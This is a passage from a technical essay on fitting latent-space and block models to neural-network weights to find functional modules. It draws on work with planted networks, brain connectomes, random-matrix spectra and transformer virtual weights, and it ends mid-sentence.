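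### Three networks hidden in one

For the first test, Watanabe and colleagues generated data from three separate networks with random weights, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs. They put the three sets of inputs and outputs side by side and used them to train a single network with 45 units in each of its three layers. Nothing in the training indicated which inputs belonged together, but the fit still split the trained network into the three original ones.

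This supports the first premise of the case for latent models, that separate functions leave a trace in the weights, but not the second, that part of the trace is something other than dense connection. Three networks with almost no weight connecting them are dense modules, and spectral clustering should find them as easily as a latent model does.

In a harder and more informative version of the test, the researchers added between one and ten extra bundles to the networks that generated the data, for example from the inputs of the first network to the hidden units of the second. The fit still recovered the groups almost correctly with up to seven extra bundles, but failed with eight or more. The three original networks have two bundles each, six in total. With seven more, over half of all bundles run between networks, so the planted networks are no longer dense modules in any useful sense.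 The groups within each layer still differ in what they connect to, and the fit could use those differences.

The fit fails from eight bundles onwards. There are only twelve places to put a bundle between different networks, and as they fill up, groups in the same layer come to have the same partners. Two groups of inputs that feed the same hidden groups have the same role in the graph, even if they come from different planted networks. The fit therefore merges them, which is arguably correct for the graph but does not recover the planted networks.

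The results would be more convincing with a score for how many units ended up in the right group, but the researchers presented the recovered structures only as diagrams. They also didn't run spectral clustering, co-clustering or k-means on the same networks. K-means on the rows of the connection tables would probably do well here, since units in a planted group share many individual partners.

### Modularity and test error

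Watanabe and colleagues also proposed using the groups to judge whether training had gone well. If the data come from independent sources, a network that keeps the sources separate should make smaller errors on new examples. To measure this separation, they built a graph in which the edge between two units counts their shared neighbours, and computed the modularity of the fitted groups on it. (A graph of shared neighbours can hide role groups, as the example with b3 showed, but here the question was only how separate the groups were.)

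They trained 300 networks for each of nine combinations of L1 penalty and threshold. In one combination, modularity and test error had a correlation of −0.61, so more modular networks tended to do better. In another, the correlation was 0.04. They then made the inputs of the three sources increasingly dependent on one another. The correlation stayed near −0.6 up to moderate dependence, weakened to about zero when dependence was strong, and reached 0.14 at the highest level of dependence.

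The last experiment used real data on 1,905 Japanese municipalities. The networks had 24 inputs, such as population and number of businesses, two hidden layers of 20 units, and 18 outputs, such as births and divorces. Across 300 trained networks, the correlation between modularity and test error was −0.028. Modularity therefore seems to indicate good training only when the task consists of separate parts, and with real data one rarely knows in advance whether it does.

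Some of the groups in the municipal network could be interpreted. One chain of groups ran from the working-age population, the number of households and the number of executives to four outputs, all counts of particular kinds of household. This link is plausible, but the 2017 paper didn't ablate the groups to check that the outputs depended on the chain. The researchers wrote that some groups were robust and others sensitive to the settings, and that evaluating such structures needs a statistical test. *Goodness-of-fit Test for Latent Block Models* (2019) concerns a test of this kind, for models that group the rows and columns of a table.

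These results are also limited to small networks, with at most 135 units, that the L1 penalty made sparse. Replacing weights with zeros and ones discards their signs and sizes, and the results depend on the threshold used.

### What each group does

The follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018), addressed signs and function. It gave each group separate probabilities for positive and negative connections to every unit in the adjacent layers. It also changed the likelihood so that absent connections count as evidence, which lets the method handle units that have no connections on one side.

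They then measured what each group does with a form of ablation:

- The effect of an input on a group is the typical change in the group's activations when that input is replaced by its average over the training data.
- The effect of a group on an output is the typical change in that output when all the group's activations are replaced by their averages.

"Typical" here means the square root of the mean squared change over the data, summed over the units when the effect is on a group. The second measure is close to the definition of a functional module because it shows which outputs depend on the group.

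With three planted networks, now with two hidden layers each, every group affected and responded to only its own network. Another network predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrot from their prices over the previous 36 months. In its second hidden layer, one group contributed mainly to the prediction for taro and another mainly to those for radish and carrot. In the first hidden layer, one group used the previous month's prices, while another also used prices from one and two years earlier.

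Results were less clear for a network that classified small drawings of ten shapes. Some groups made sense, such as one in the first hidden layer that depended on the region around the top of the hearts and mattered for recognising hearts and diamonds. But several groups in the same layer used similar pixels or contributed to similar outputs, and the researchers wrote that this made the groups' specific roles hard to interpret. The fourth premise fails for any two groups that differ in their connections but not in what they do.

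The study also did not compare its groups with random groups of the same size. This comparison matters because any set of hidden units has some pattern of effects on the outputs, and people can usually find a description for it. Casper and colleagues made the comparison for spectral clusters, with mixed results. Groups from a mixture model might do better or worse.

The researchers' own remedy was to group units by their effects and not by their connections. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, described each hidden unit by a row of numbers, its sensitivity to every input and its effect on every output. They then approximated the whole table V as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

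V ≈ TU

Each row of U describes a task, meaning a set of inputs and the outputs they influence. Each row of T gives one unit's share in every task, so a unit can have several tasks, and units in different layers can share one. This method also recovered three planted networks, without any model of the weights. The planted test looks rather easy, since quite different methods pass it.

A few months later, Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, replaced the effects with signed correlations and merged units step by step into a tree of clusters. On handwritten digits, one of the four broadest clusters correlated positively with the answer "6" and negatively with "7". The tree does not require a fixed number of groups, unlike the earlier methods, whose results could change greatly with that number. Watanabe conceded that nobody can say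 which clustering criterion is best, because interpretability has no mathematical definition.

Within about a year, this line of work moved from fitting a model to weights to studying what units do on data. The most developed attempt at a weight-based latent model therefore stopped before anyone compared it with standard clustering. This shift doesn't show that the weights lack information about modules.

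### Positions in recurrent networks

These fits all use discrete groups. It is unclear whether anyone has fitted the distance model, the eigenmodel or the attribute model to trained artificial weights, as statisticians do with friendship networks. Research on recurrent networks has done something similar using a different approach.

*Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) studies networks in which each weight is the inner product of two short vectors, one for the receiving unit and one for the sending unit. The dot product model with sending and receiving positions has the same form, except that its inner product gives the probability of an edge instead of a weight. Each unit also belongs to a population, and each population draws its vectors from its own normal distribution, so the network is a latent-position model with clusters. The researchers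 constructed the weights this way, so the paper doesn't show that ordinary training leads to such a structure. Dubreuil and colleagues did later fit mixtures of this kind to trained low-rank networks (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2022).

In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on simple tasks from neuroscience without restricting their weights. The change in the weights was close to low-rank, meaning that a few dimensions per unit describe it well. The trained weights are the sum of this change and the random initial weights, which have no such simple description. A model with a few latent dimensions might therefore fit the change much better than the final weights, but fitting the change requires a copy of the initial weights. These tasks were low-dimensional, and a network that learns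 many things at once may need many more dimensions.

### Two partitions of the same brains

Latent models are much more common in the study of connectomes, which are maps of the connections in a nervous system. *Latent Space Models for Neural Data*, a tutorial for the statistics software library Edward, teaches the latent distance model using the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. It doesn't compare the resulting positions with known types of neuron, but other connectome studies do.

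*On a 'Two Truths' Phenomenon in Spectral Graph Clustering* (Priebe, Park and colleagues, 2019) studies 114 human connectomes from brain scans, two for each of 57 people. The nodes are about 40,000 small brain regions, not single neurons, and the edges are estimated bundles of nerve fibres. Each region has two known labels: its hemisphere (left or right) and its tissue type (grey or white matter).

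The researchers computed positions for the regions in two ways. One uses the eigenvectors of the table of edges A, and the other those of the normalised table

D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where D again has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal. They then clustered the positions with a mixture of normal distributions. On almost all of the connectomes, clusters from the normalised table matched the hemispheres better than the tissue types, and clusters from the plain table matched the tissue types better than the hemispheres.

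A block model with two groups explains the difference. Let a and c be the densities of edges inside the two groups and b the density between them. For the hemispheres, a and c are both much larger than b, so each hemisphere is a dense module. For the tissue types, only one group is dense inside, and edges are sparse both within the other group and between the two, which is a core-periphery pattern. Members of the core have many more connections than other nodes, and normalising by degree reduces this difference. In graphs simulated from a four-group model (left grey, left white, right grey and right white), each method found its own partition almost perfectly more than 95% of the time.

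The match was looser on the real connectomes. The number of clusters was chosen automatically, and the plain table usually produced 10 to 50, too many to closely match a division into two. The result is about which of the two labels each method matches better.

Filan and colleagues' spectral clustering counts as normalised, because D⁻¹L and the normalised adjacency matrix lead to the same groupings in the ideal case. If trained networks contain a core of heavily connected units, that method is poorly suited to finding it. Clustering the unnormalised adjacency matrix is an easy way to check for such a core and needs no new model. The result also makes it risky to call a method wrong just because its groups don't match the available labels, since it may have found another real division of the same graph.

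### Recovering cell types from wiring

Neuroscientists have sorted neurons into types by shape, chemistry and position for over a century. This gives latent models something to aim at. Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, fitted a block model to 950 cells from a mouse retina. Nearby cells are far more likely to connect, so they let the probability of a connection depend on the distance d between two cells as well as on their types:

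p = p_min + (p_max − p_min) / (1 + exp((d − μ)/λ))

Each pair of types has its own μ and λ. The probability is halfway between its extremes at distance μ, and λ sets how gradually it falls with distance. The method infers the number of types as well. Some versions of the model also use the depths of each cell's body and synapses.

The cell types the model found broadly matched the anatomists' division into ganglion cells, bipolar cells and two classes of amacrine cell. The model found fewer types than the 71 in the anatomists' finest list. The match improved as the model used more of the information that anatomists use.

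Without distances, the same kind of model failed. It returned small local cliques, because nearby cells share partners whatever their type. In simulated data with known types, a plain block model also found far too many groups.

A model's accuracy at predicting connections was a poor guide to whether its groups were right. When Jonas and Kording hid some of the connections and predicted them, most methods scored about 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The clustered distance model of Handcock and colleagues also predicted connections reasonably well, but its clusters differed greatly from the anatomists' types. This is direct evidence from brains that the third premise can hold while the fourth fails. A latent model that predicts held-out weights well could still sort a trained network's units into useless groups.

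The same study covered 279 neurons of *C. elegans*, using 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 electrical ones. The groups roughly separated motor, sensory and connecting neurons, but often merged several known types. The study also covered part of a 1970s microprocessor, the MOS 6502, with transistors as nodes. One group contained the clocked transistors that store information, and others contained mostly inverters or transistors that control particular registers. Like a trained network, the microprocessor is an artificial computing system, but its designers reused standard arrangements of transistors. The model's input also again included the transistors' positions.

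Mehta, Goldin and Ascoli (2023), in *Circuit analysis of the Drosophila brain using connectivity-based neuronal classification*, studied a much larger network of 19,902 fruit fly neurons. Their data recorded where the branches of two neurons overlap, but not whether they form synapses there. They therefore assumed that each overlap becomes a synapse with probability 0.15, so two neurons with eight overlaps have a 73% chance of being connected. They generated 100 random graphs this way, gave every neuron a sending and a receiving position with 11 dimensions each, clustered these positions, and kept the groups that were stable across the graphs. This put 78% of the neurons into 54 classes.

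They then measured what share of the information in one classification is supplied by another. The classes were nearly independent of which neurotransmitter a neuron uses and when it developed, with shares of at most about 0.2. The share was below 0.3 for shape and about 0.6 for position in the brain. Mehta and colleagues conclude that wiring captures something that the traditional classifications miss. That may be right, but meaningless classes would also show low agreement with those classifications, so this result doesn't confirm it.

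Their comparison with dense modules is more useful here, because an earlier study had divided the same neurons into communities by maximising modularity. A neuron's class supplied 84% of the information about its community, compared with 43% in the other direction. Most of this difference arises because the classes are finer; the two figures imply that they contain about twice as much information as the communities. If the block model had simply subdivided the communities, the shares would have been 100% and about 51%. The block model therefore mostly split dense modules into smaller groups and cut across them only to a limited extent.

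Cho's blog post *Stochastic variational inference for low-rank stochastic block models* describes an informal experiment that directly compares two ways of clustering 134,181 fly neurons with about 2.7 million connections. The first fits a block model. The second, a standard alternative, compresses each neuron's list of partners into fewer dimensions and then applies k-means. Both methods used 1,024 clusters. Cho matched clusters one-to-one with 729 known types of visual neuron and counted how many of the 46,479 visual neurons were in the cluster matched to their type.

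| Method | Neurons matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Block model | 3,019 | 6.5% |
| Compression and k-means | 1,550 | 3.3% |
| Random groups with the true sizes | 1,235 | 2.7% |
| Random groups of roughly equal size | 985 | 2.1% |

The block model did clearly better, though it still placed few neurons correctly. Cho calls his code naive and potentially buggy. He also notes that anatomists classify these neurons by the types of neuron they connect to, which favours a block model.

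He explains the difference with a case in which every cell of type X connects to exactly one cell of type Y, and each to a different one. No two X cells share a partner, so comparing their lists of partners can't show that they are alike. A block model can group them because they all connect to type Y. The 2017 mixture model for trained networks would fail on this pattern because it gives each group preferences for individual units. In that respect it is closer to k-means on the rows than to the block models that work well on brains.

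### Distance, repetition and known types

Brains contain many copies of the same parts. The fly's visual system, for example, uses copies of the same cells to process many points in the field of view. *Neuronal "parts list" and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) identified new cell types, most of which have between 10 and 100 cells. This repetition gives a block model many examples of each connection pattern. A fully connected artificial layer has no developmental programme that produces copies, and all its units start with the same activation function and with random weights. A convolutional network applies copies of each filter across the image, but the weight graph represents these copies as a single node, so a block model has no separate copies to group.

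Trained networks also lack physical distance between units. This removes one source of misleading groups, but also a source of information that made the retina fits work. The closest counterpart is a unit's layer, which can dominate a partition as location did in the retina. Restricting each group to a single layer accounts for this effect, as modelling distance did for Jonas and Kording. One could also add other measurements of each unit, such as its bias, to the likelihood, as they did with cell depth.

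Trained networks have no independent list of unit types, and this is the hardest thing to replace when applying methods from brain wiring. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that connectivity can identify cell types that are hard to tell apart by shape, and researchers can check such claims against genetic evidence. Interpretability researchers have a different advantage, since they know every weight exactly and can ablate any unit on any input.

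Recovering every cell type would not show that latent models find functional modules, because a cell type is a role group, whose members do the same job in different places. The circuit that processes one spot in the visual field contains several types working together. The local cliques that a plain block model found in the retina may therefore be closer than cell types to the modules interpretability researchers want.

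## Where trained weights break the statistical assumptions

Latent models make assumptions that fit friendship networks better than trained weights. A better model can fix some of the mismatches, but others come from the weight graph itself, so they remain under any model and affect clustering too.

### Interchangeable units

A model treats nodes as exchangeable if relabelling them doesn't change the probability of the graph. Hoff uses this property to justify latent models in general. By results of Hoover and Aldous, if a model is exchangeable for every number of nodes, one can write each edge as

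yᵢⱼ = h(μ, uᵢ, uⱼ, εᵢⱼ)

where μ is common to the whole graph, each node has its own independent latent variable u, and ε is independent noise for each pair. For exchangeable nodes, then, the latent form costs nothing extra.

Hidden units within a layer meet this condition surprisingly well. Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018), in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, proved that they stay exchangeable throughout training:

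1. The initial weights are independent random draws, so every ordering of the units is equally likely.
2. A training step depends on a unit's weights and not on its number. Swapping two units before the step therefore gives the same result as swapping them afterwards.
3. Every ordering is thus still equally likely after the step, and after all later steps.

The proof covers ordinary gradient descent and common variants such as Adam. *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar proof that also covers biases, convolutional channels and normalisation layers. Both results concern all the networks that different random initialisations could have produced. Within one trained network, the units may differ greatly, just as people in a friendship network do.

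Units in different layers are not exchangeable, and neither are input pixels or output scores, because each has a fixed meaning. This is easy to fix by assuming exchangeability only within each hidden layer, giving each layer its own groups, and giving every input and output its own parameters.

The requirement that the property hold for every number of nodes is harder to meet. A sample of 100 units from a trained 200-unit layer should look like a trained 100-unit layer, but it doesn't, because half of a trained layer can't do the whole task. Suppose training randomly assigns ten jobs to ten units, one each. The units are exchangeable, but no two can have the same job, and independent latent variables cannot reproduce this constraint. This exception is awkward because people hope to find such a division of labour. It probably matters little in wide layers, though, because the correlation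 between exchangeable units can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.004 for 256 units.

The theorem also places no limit on how complicated u can be. An untrained network with random weights is exchangeable too, and it has no groups. So exchangeability supports the latent form but gives no reason to expect a few groups or dimensions to be enough.

### Weights that depend on one another

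Latent-space models treat edges as independent given the latent variables. This is exactly true, before training, of networks that Filan and colleagues initialized using random tags on the hidden neurons. They multiplied the initial weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and those between neurons with different tags by 0.6, which produces a weighted block model with known groups. Training then adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single error, so they are no longer independent given the tags.

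Suppose two hidden units always have the same activation a, and an output receives w₁a + w₂a. The output depends only on the sum of the two weights, so training could settle on 0.5 and 0.5, or on 3 and −2. In the second case the graph has two heavy edges that mostly cancel, but a likelihood counts them as two separate pieces of evidence for a strong connection.

There are also dependences between layers. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that for every hidden ReLU unit

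(sum of squared incoming weights) − (sum of squared outgoing weights) = constant

Suppose the constant is 0, the squared incoming weights add up to 4, and there are two outgoing weights. If one of them is 1.2, the other must be 1.6 or −1.6. One such equation among hundreds of weights does little harm to a fit. The equation also doesn't hold exactly in practice. For instance, *Keep the Momentum* (2024) found no such conserved quantity for ReLU networks trained with momentum, which many optimisers use.

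Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) describe a stronger dependence in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*. When they trained the same architecture from different initialisations, the activations of a hidden layer differed roughly by a rotation, and the weights of the next layer rotated to match. Fitting each layer separately does not capture this dependence between layers.

The main danger is that dependence between weights makes the evidence for a partition look stronger than it is. If one partition describes a graph in 20 fewer bits than another, it is about a million times more probable. But if every weight had an exact duplicate, the real saving would be 10 bits, or a factor of about a thousand. Real dependence is less regular than duplication, but it can inflate the apparent saving in the same way and lead a block model to find too many groups.

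No standard block model fixes this. A practical workaround is to train the network several times and treat each run as one observation, since separate runs are independent. Individual units won't match between runs, so one would have to compare the tables of connections between groups instead.

### What an edge weight measures

Rescaling a hidden ReLU unit changes the graph but not the network's function. Take a unit with two incoming weights of 1, a bias of −1 and two outgoing weights of 2. The table shows its edges before and after one multiplies the incoming weights and the bias by ten and divides the outgoing weights by ten, and in two standardised versions:

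| Version of the unit | Each incoming weight | Each outgoing weight | Share of its edge weight on the incoming side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Rescaled by ten | 10 | 0.2 | 98% |
| Incoming side set to length √2 | 0.82 | 2.45 | 25% |
| Both sides of equal length | 1.28 | 1.57 | 45% |

(Length means the square root of the sum of squares, and the incoming side includes the bias.)

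Suppose a ReLU unit's incoming weights total 2 and its outgoing weights total 4. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but raises the unit's degree (the sum of its edge weights) from 6 to 20.4. A method that keeps heavy edges inside clusters would tend to group the original unit with its targets and the rescaled one with its inputs. A weighted block model would probably separate the rescaled unit from an unchanged unit with the same role, because their weights differ tenfold. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that every hidden unit has one such free positive factor. Filan and colleagues' digit networks have 1,024 hidden units, so each network belongs to a 1,024-dimensional family of weight settings that compute the same function.

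Normalisation picks one member of this family. The last two rows of the table show two reasonable conventions, which put most of the unit's edge weight in different places. Filan and colleagues used the first when they trained networks for low n-cuts, but not when they measured ordinary fully connected networks. The second gives the smallest sum of squares, so L2 regularisation pushes networks towards it. Du and colleagues' theorem implies that small initial weights also keep a network close to it, at least under idealised training. Trained networks are therefore unlikely to have completely arbitrary scales, and the tenfold example exaggerates the practical problem.

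Ordinary degree correction doesn't solve the problem, because it gives each unit one factor for all its edges, while rescaling makes some edges heavier and others lighter. Two factors do solve it:

typical size of the weight from i to j = sᵢ · rⱼ · ω

Here s is a unit's sending factor, r is its receiving factor, and ω depends only on the two groups. Rescaling a unit by ten multiplies its r by ten and divides its s by ten, but leaves the groups unchanged. This invariance is exact if one fits the logarithms of the absolute weights. The drawback is that a unit with almost no effect on the output then counts as much as a crucial one.

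Rescaling is not the only change that leaves the function intact. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several others:

- A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights.
- One can duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.
- One can change the input weights in any direction in which the data never vary. For example, the corner pixels of handwritten digits are nearly always black, so their weights hardly matter.

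Deleting silent units and merging duplicates resolves the first two. The third requires looking at the data. The score in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) also requires data, since it multiplies the variance of a unit's activation by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Rescaling units leaves this product unchanged, but it can arbitrarily reorder a ranking by variance alone.

### Signs, weak weights and heavy tails

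Many latent-space models are defined for edges that are either present or absent. An unpruned layer has a weight for every pair of units, and about half of these weights may be negative. Taking absolute values or applying a threshold can erase a pattern in the weights.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each divided into two equal groups, A and B. Weights between matching groups average +0.1 and the others average −0.1, with random noise of standard deviation 1 on top. The noise hides this difference in any single weight, but the difference adds up over many weights. If all 500 inputs in group A rise by 1, the outputs in A rise by 50 on average and those in B fall by 50, while the noise typically shifts each output by about 22. The groups therefore matter to what the layer does. But the absolute weights have the same distribution whether or not the groups match, so a graph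 of absolute weights cannot show the groups at any threshold.

A weighted block model can represent this pattern with a normal distribution for each pair of groups. Hoff sorts edges into several ordered levels instead of using a threshold. For weights, these levels could run from strongly negative to strongly positive.

A block model that assumes normal distributions could mistake a trained network's extreme weights for small extra groups. According to *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the weights of well-trained models typically follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. Out of a million weights, about 3,500 would lie more than four standard deviations from zero, compared with 63 for a normal distribution. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky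 and colleagues (2026) examined the language model Llama-3-8B and found 883,337 such weights, about 1,600 per million, in its query matrices (one of the sets of matrices inside its attention heads). These weights can't just be discarded, because setting them to zero lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66% to 49%. The natural fix is to give each pair of groups a distribution with heavier tails.

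### Units with several jobs

Superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons, conflicts with giving each unit one group. A small example shows how it could work. Two hidden units without an activation function have to pass on three features, each from its own input to its own output:

| Feature | Weight to and from unit 1 | Weight to and from unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
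| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only A is active, with strength 1, the three outputs receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves exactly the right answer. The same works for B or C alone. If B and C are active together, their outputs are at half strength, so the scheme is useful when features rarely occur together.

This network performs three separate computations with only two units, so no partition of the units can give each computation its own group. Mixed membership lets unit 1 belong to all three features, but ordinary memberships are nonnegative shares, so they cannot represent the negative weights that keep the features apart. Signed positions preserve the signs, but everything passes through two units, so a low-rank fit to the connection from inputs to outputs finds two dimensions rather than three features.

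The remaining option is to choose different nodes, such as directions in the space of activations. In the example, the inputs show which directions matter. In the middle of a deep network, a layer's inputs are themselves mixtures, so finding the directions usually requires data.

Guth and colleagues suggest finding directions from the weights alone. They treat the neurons of a layer as independent draws from one distribution and interpret the directions in which it varies most as the learned features. In the simplest version the distribution is Gaussian, so the layer has no groups, and a block model would divide a continuous distribution arbitrarily. For a restricted type of image classifier with fixed spatial filters, wide networks sampled from such distributions classified CIFAR-10 images about as well as the trained ones. Guth and colleagues consider the Gaussian version too restrictive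 for trained networks in general. Its directions are also perpendicular, so it couldn't separate the three features in the example either.

### Groups too weak to find

Even if all the assumptions hold, the groups may leave too faint a trace. Decelle and colleagues worked out the limit for large sparse graphs with q equal groups and an average of c edges per node. If N is the number of nodes, let c_in be N times the probability of an edge within a group, and c_out be N times the probability between groups. The groups are easy to detect if

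|c_in − c_out| > q√c

With four groups and an average of 16 edges per node, the difference between c_in and c_out has to exceed 16. At the limit, c_in is 28 and c_out is 12, so a node has on average 7 neighbours in its own group and 3 in each of the others, compared with 4 in each by chance. If it averages 6 in its own group, the groups are real, but no efficient algorithm will do better than guessing on a large graph. The same limit applies to disassortative groups, because the condition uses the absolute difference. It doesn't apply if the groups differ in average degree, because the nodes can then be partly sorted by degree.

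A unit in a middle layer of Filan and colleagues' pruned digit networks has about 51 edges. With 12 equal groups, the detectability limit corresponds to about 21% of edges falling inside groups, compared with 8% by chance. This is only a rough guide because the formula ignores layers and weights. The 26% of edge weight inside their clusters seems safely above the limit, but so does the 23% in the shuffled networks, which had no groups to find. We therefore can't tell from this share whether the real groups are strong enough to detect.

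For dense matrices, the corresponding test uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix amplifies inputs in particular directions. A random matrix with m rows, n columns and independent entries of standard deviation σ has singular values up to about σ(√m + √n), which form the random bulk. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that adding a simple pattern changes the largest singular values only if the pattern's singular value exceeds a threshold, which is σ(mn)^(1/4) for independent noise.

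In the example with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the bulk ends at 63 and the threshold is 32. The pattern of ±0.1 has a singular value of 100, and in the noisy matrix it appears at about 110, far outside the bulk. A pattern of ±0.03 has a singular value of 30 and produces no visible outlier, even though it affects all million weights.

The arbitrary scale of a unit's weights can also produce outliers. In a random matrix with 256 rows and columns and σ = 1, the bulk of the singular values ends at 32. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by ten creates a singular value of about 160 without changing what the network can compute, so one should normalise the units first. Shuffling all the entries provides a second check. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) explains that if an outlier survives shuffling, it comes from a few very large weights and not from how the weights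 are arranged.

### What the spectra of trained networks look like

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) found that most singular values of trained networks' weight matrices look random and that only the largest deviate. This early result suggested that a latent model with few dimensions would capture everything the network had learned.

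The pattern is less consistent in language models. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the random bulk. The query matrices had clear outliers. The matrices that produce the output of attention stayed within the bulk in several of the layers examined, so a latent model may find little in them. Some matrices outside the attention heads had outliers at both ends, including singular values too small for a random matrix, which means that the weights almost cancel along some directions. In Pythia, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from these matrices did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. Low-dimensional latent models would discard these small components because they keep only the largest ones.

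Damage from an ablation doesn't show that the ablated weights contain a pattern. In the same study, Staats and colleagues froze two layers of an image classifier at their random initial values and trained the rest, and the classifier reached 46% accuracy. When they removed most of the frozen layers' singular values, accuracy fell to chance. The frozen layers contained no learned structure, but the later layers had come to depend on them.

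Dewage and colleagues report far more outliers in 11 transformers, often more than a third of all singular values. These counts are probably much too high. They estimate the noise from the median singular value and then apply the standard formula for the edge of the bulk. For a square matrix, this puts the edge at twice the median squared singular value, but in a purely random square matrix the edge is about six times that median. The table compares some of their counts with the counts this procedure would give for pure noise. "Share" is the outliers' share of the sum of squared singular values.

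| Attention matrices | Singular values per layer | Reported outliers | Share | Outliers in pure noise | Share in pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, query | 4,096 | 1,519 | 88% | about 1,290 | 72% |
| Llama-2-7B, output | 4,096 | 1,393 | 79% | about 1,290 | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B, value | 1,024 | 219 | 43% | about 140 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value | 128 | 13 | 16% | about 11 | 15% |

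In most cases, the real matrices do differ from noise, but by much less than the counts suggest. Setting all the supposed outliers in Mistral-7B to zero reduced its MMLU score from 63% to 27% (guessing gives 25%). This is unsurprising, since these outliers made up most of the weights' total squared size. The supposed noise also mattered, because removing about a fifth of the value matrices' singular values in Llama-3-8B, all below the threshold, reduced the score to the level of guessing too.

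### Which problems clustering shares

Layers, signs, heavy tails and multiple memberships cause problems for some latent models, but existing variants can handle each one. It is unclear whether anyone has combined these variants in one model of trained weights. Clustering methods can be adapted in similar ways, such as by using signed versions of modularity or co-clustering adjacent layers.

Arbitrary scales, silent units and superposition affect the edges or the nodes before any method is applied, so they are as serious for clustering as for latent-space models. The two-factor model has an advantage over the n-cut because it is automatically unaffected by rescaling, but normalising the weights first gives clustering much of the same benefit. If a latent model beats clustering on raw weights, the only reason may be that it handles scale better.

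Dependence between weights is mainly a problem for likelihood-based models, since clustering can find a partition without assuming independence. But dependence also affects tests of whether the clusters are significant. For example, shuffling the weights breaks up near-duplicate units, so a network with such units can differ from its shuffled versions even if it has no modules. Detectability limits apply to both likelihood-based models and clustering, and the only remedies for weak groups are more data, such as repeated training runs, or information from outside the weight graph.

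## Transformers, where the connections are already inner products

Language models are transformers, which have no direct weights between neurons in different layers, unlike plain layered networks. Their neurons and attention heads read from and add to the residual stream, a vector with a fixed number d of coordinates at each position in the text. Anyone drawing a weight graph of a transformer therefore first has to work out what its edges are.

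*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022), an early attempt on Meta's OPT models, dismissed graph modularity because it "doesn't really work". The main obstacle was attention, since text varies in length and there is no obvious way to choose the size of an attention graph. Later work avoids this problem by using only the weights that components use to read from and write to the residual stream, because those weights are the same for every text.

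### Effective connections through the stream

Each neuron i has a read vector rᵢ and a write vector wᵢ, both with d coordinates. If the stream holds the vector s, the neuron computes its activation

aᵢ = φ(rᵢ · s + bᵢ)

and adds aᵢwᵢ to the stream. Later components only add vectors of their own, so the input of a neuron j in a later layer is

rⱼ · s = aᵢ(wᵢ · rⱼ) + the contributions of everything else

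The inner product wᵢ · rⱼ multiplies the activation of neuron i just as an ordinary weight would. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call such products virtual weights in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Virtual weights can connect neurons any number of layers apart.

Most transformers also normalise the stream before each read. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) folds the fixed parts of this step into the read vectors. That leaves a division by the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates, which depends on the text. This division rescales everything a neuron reads at a given position by the same factor, so it doesn't change which of the neuron's incoming connections are strongest.

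### A latent model with nothing left to fit

Take two layers, make the write vectors of the earlier one the rows of a table X, and make the read vectors of the later one the rows of a table Y. Ignoring normalisation, the table of all connections between the layers is

M = XYᵀ

The matrix of connections between two layers has rank at most d, the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers, d is 768 and each layer has 3,072 neurons. The 9.4 million connections between two layers are therefore determined by 4.7 million numbers. This is exactly the directed dot product model, with weights in place of probabilities. The write vectors are the sending positions and the read vectors the receiving positions, and both are stored in the model's files.

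Fitting the same model with d dimensions would return less than that. Suppose the fit finds tables X′ and Y′ that also reproduce M exactly, and all four tables have rank d.

1. The columns of X and the columns of X′ both span the column space of M, so X′ = XA for some invertible table A.
2. Substituting this gives XYᵀ = XAY′ᵀ. Because X has rank d, we can cancel it, which leaves Yᵀ = AY′ᵀ.
3. Therefore Y′ = Y(A⁻¹)ᵀ.

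The fit returns the true read and write vectors, transformed by an unknown linear map. To learn anything more, we need a model that has fewer dimensions or sorts the vectors into groups.

The stream does remove one difficulty of fitting each weight matrix separately. All the vectors use the stream's coordinates, so one can compare neurons from different layers. To avoid the ambiguity in A, one can measure the difference between two writers i and k by its effect on the readers:

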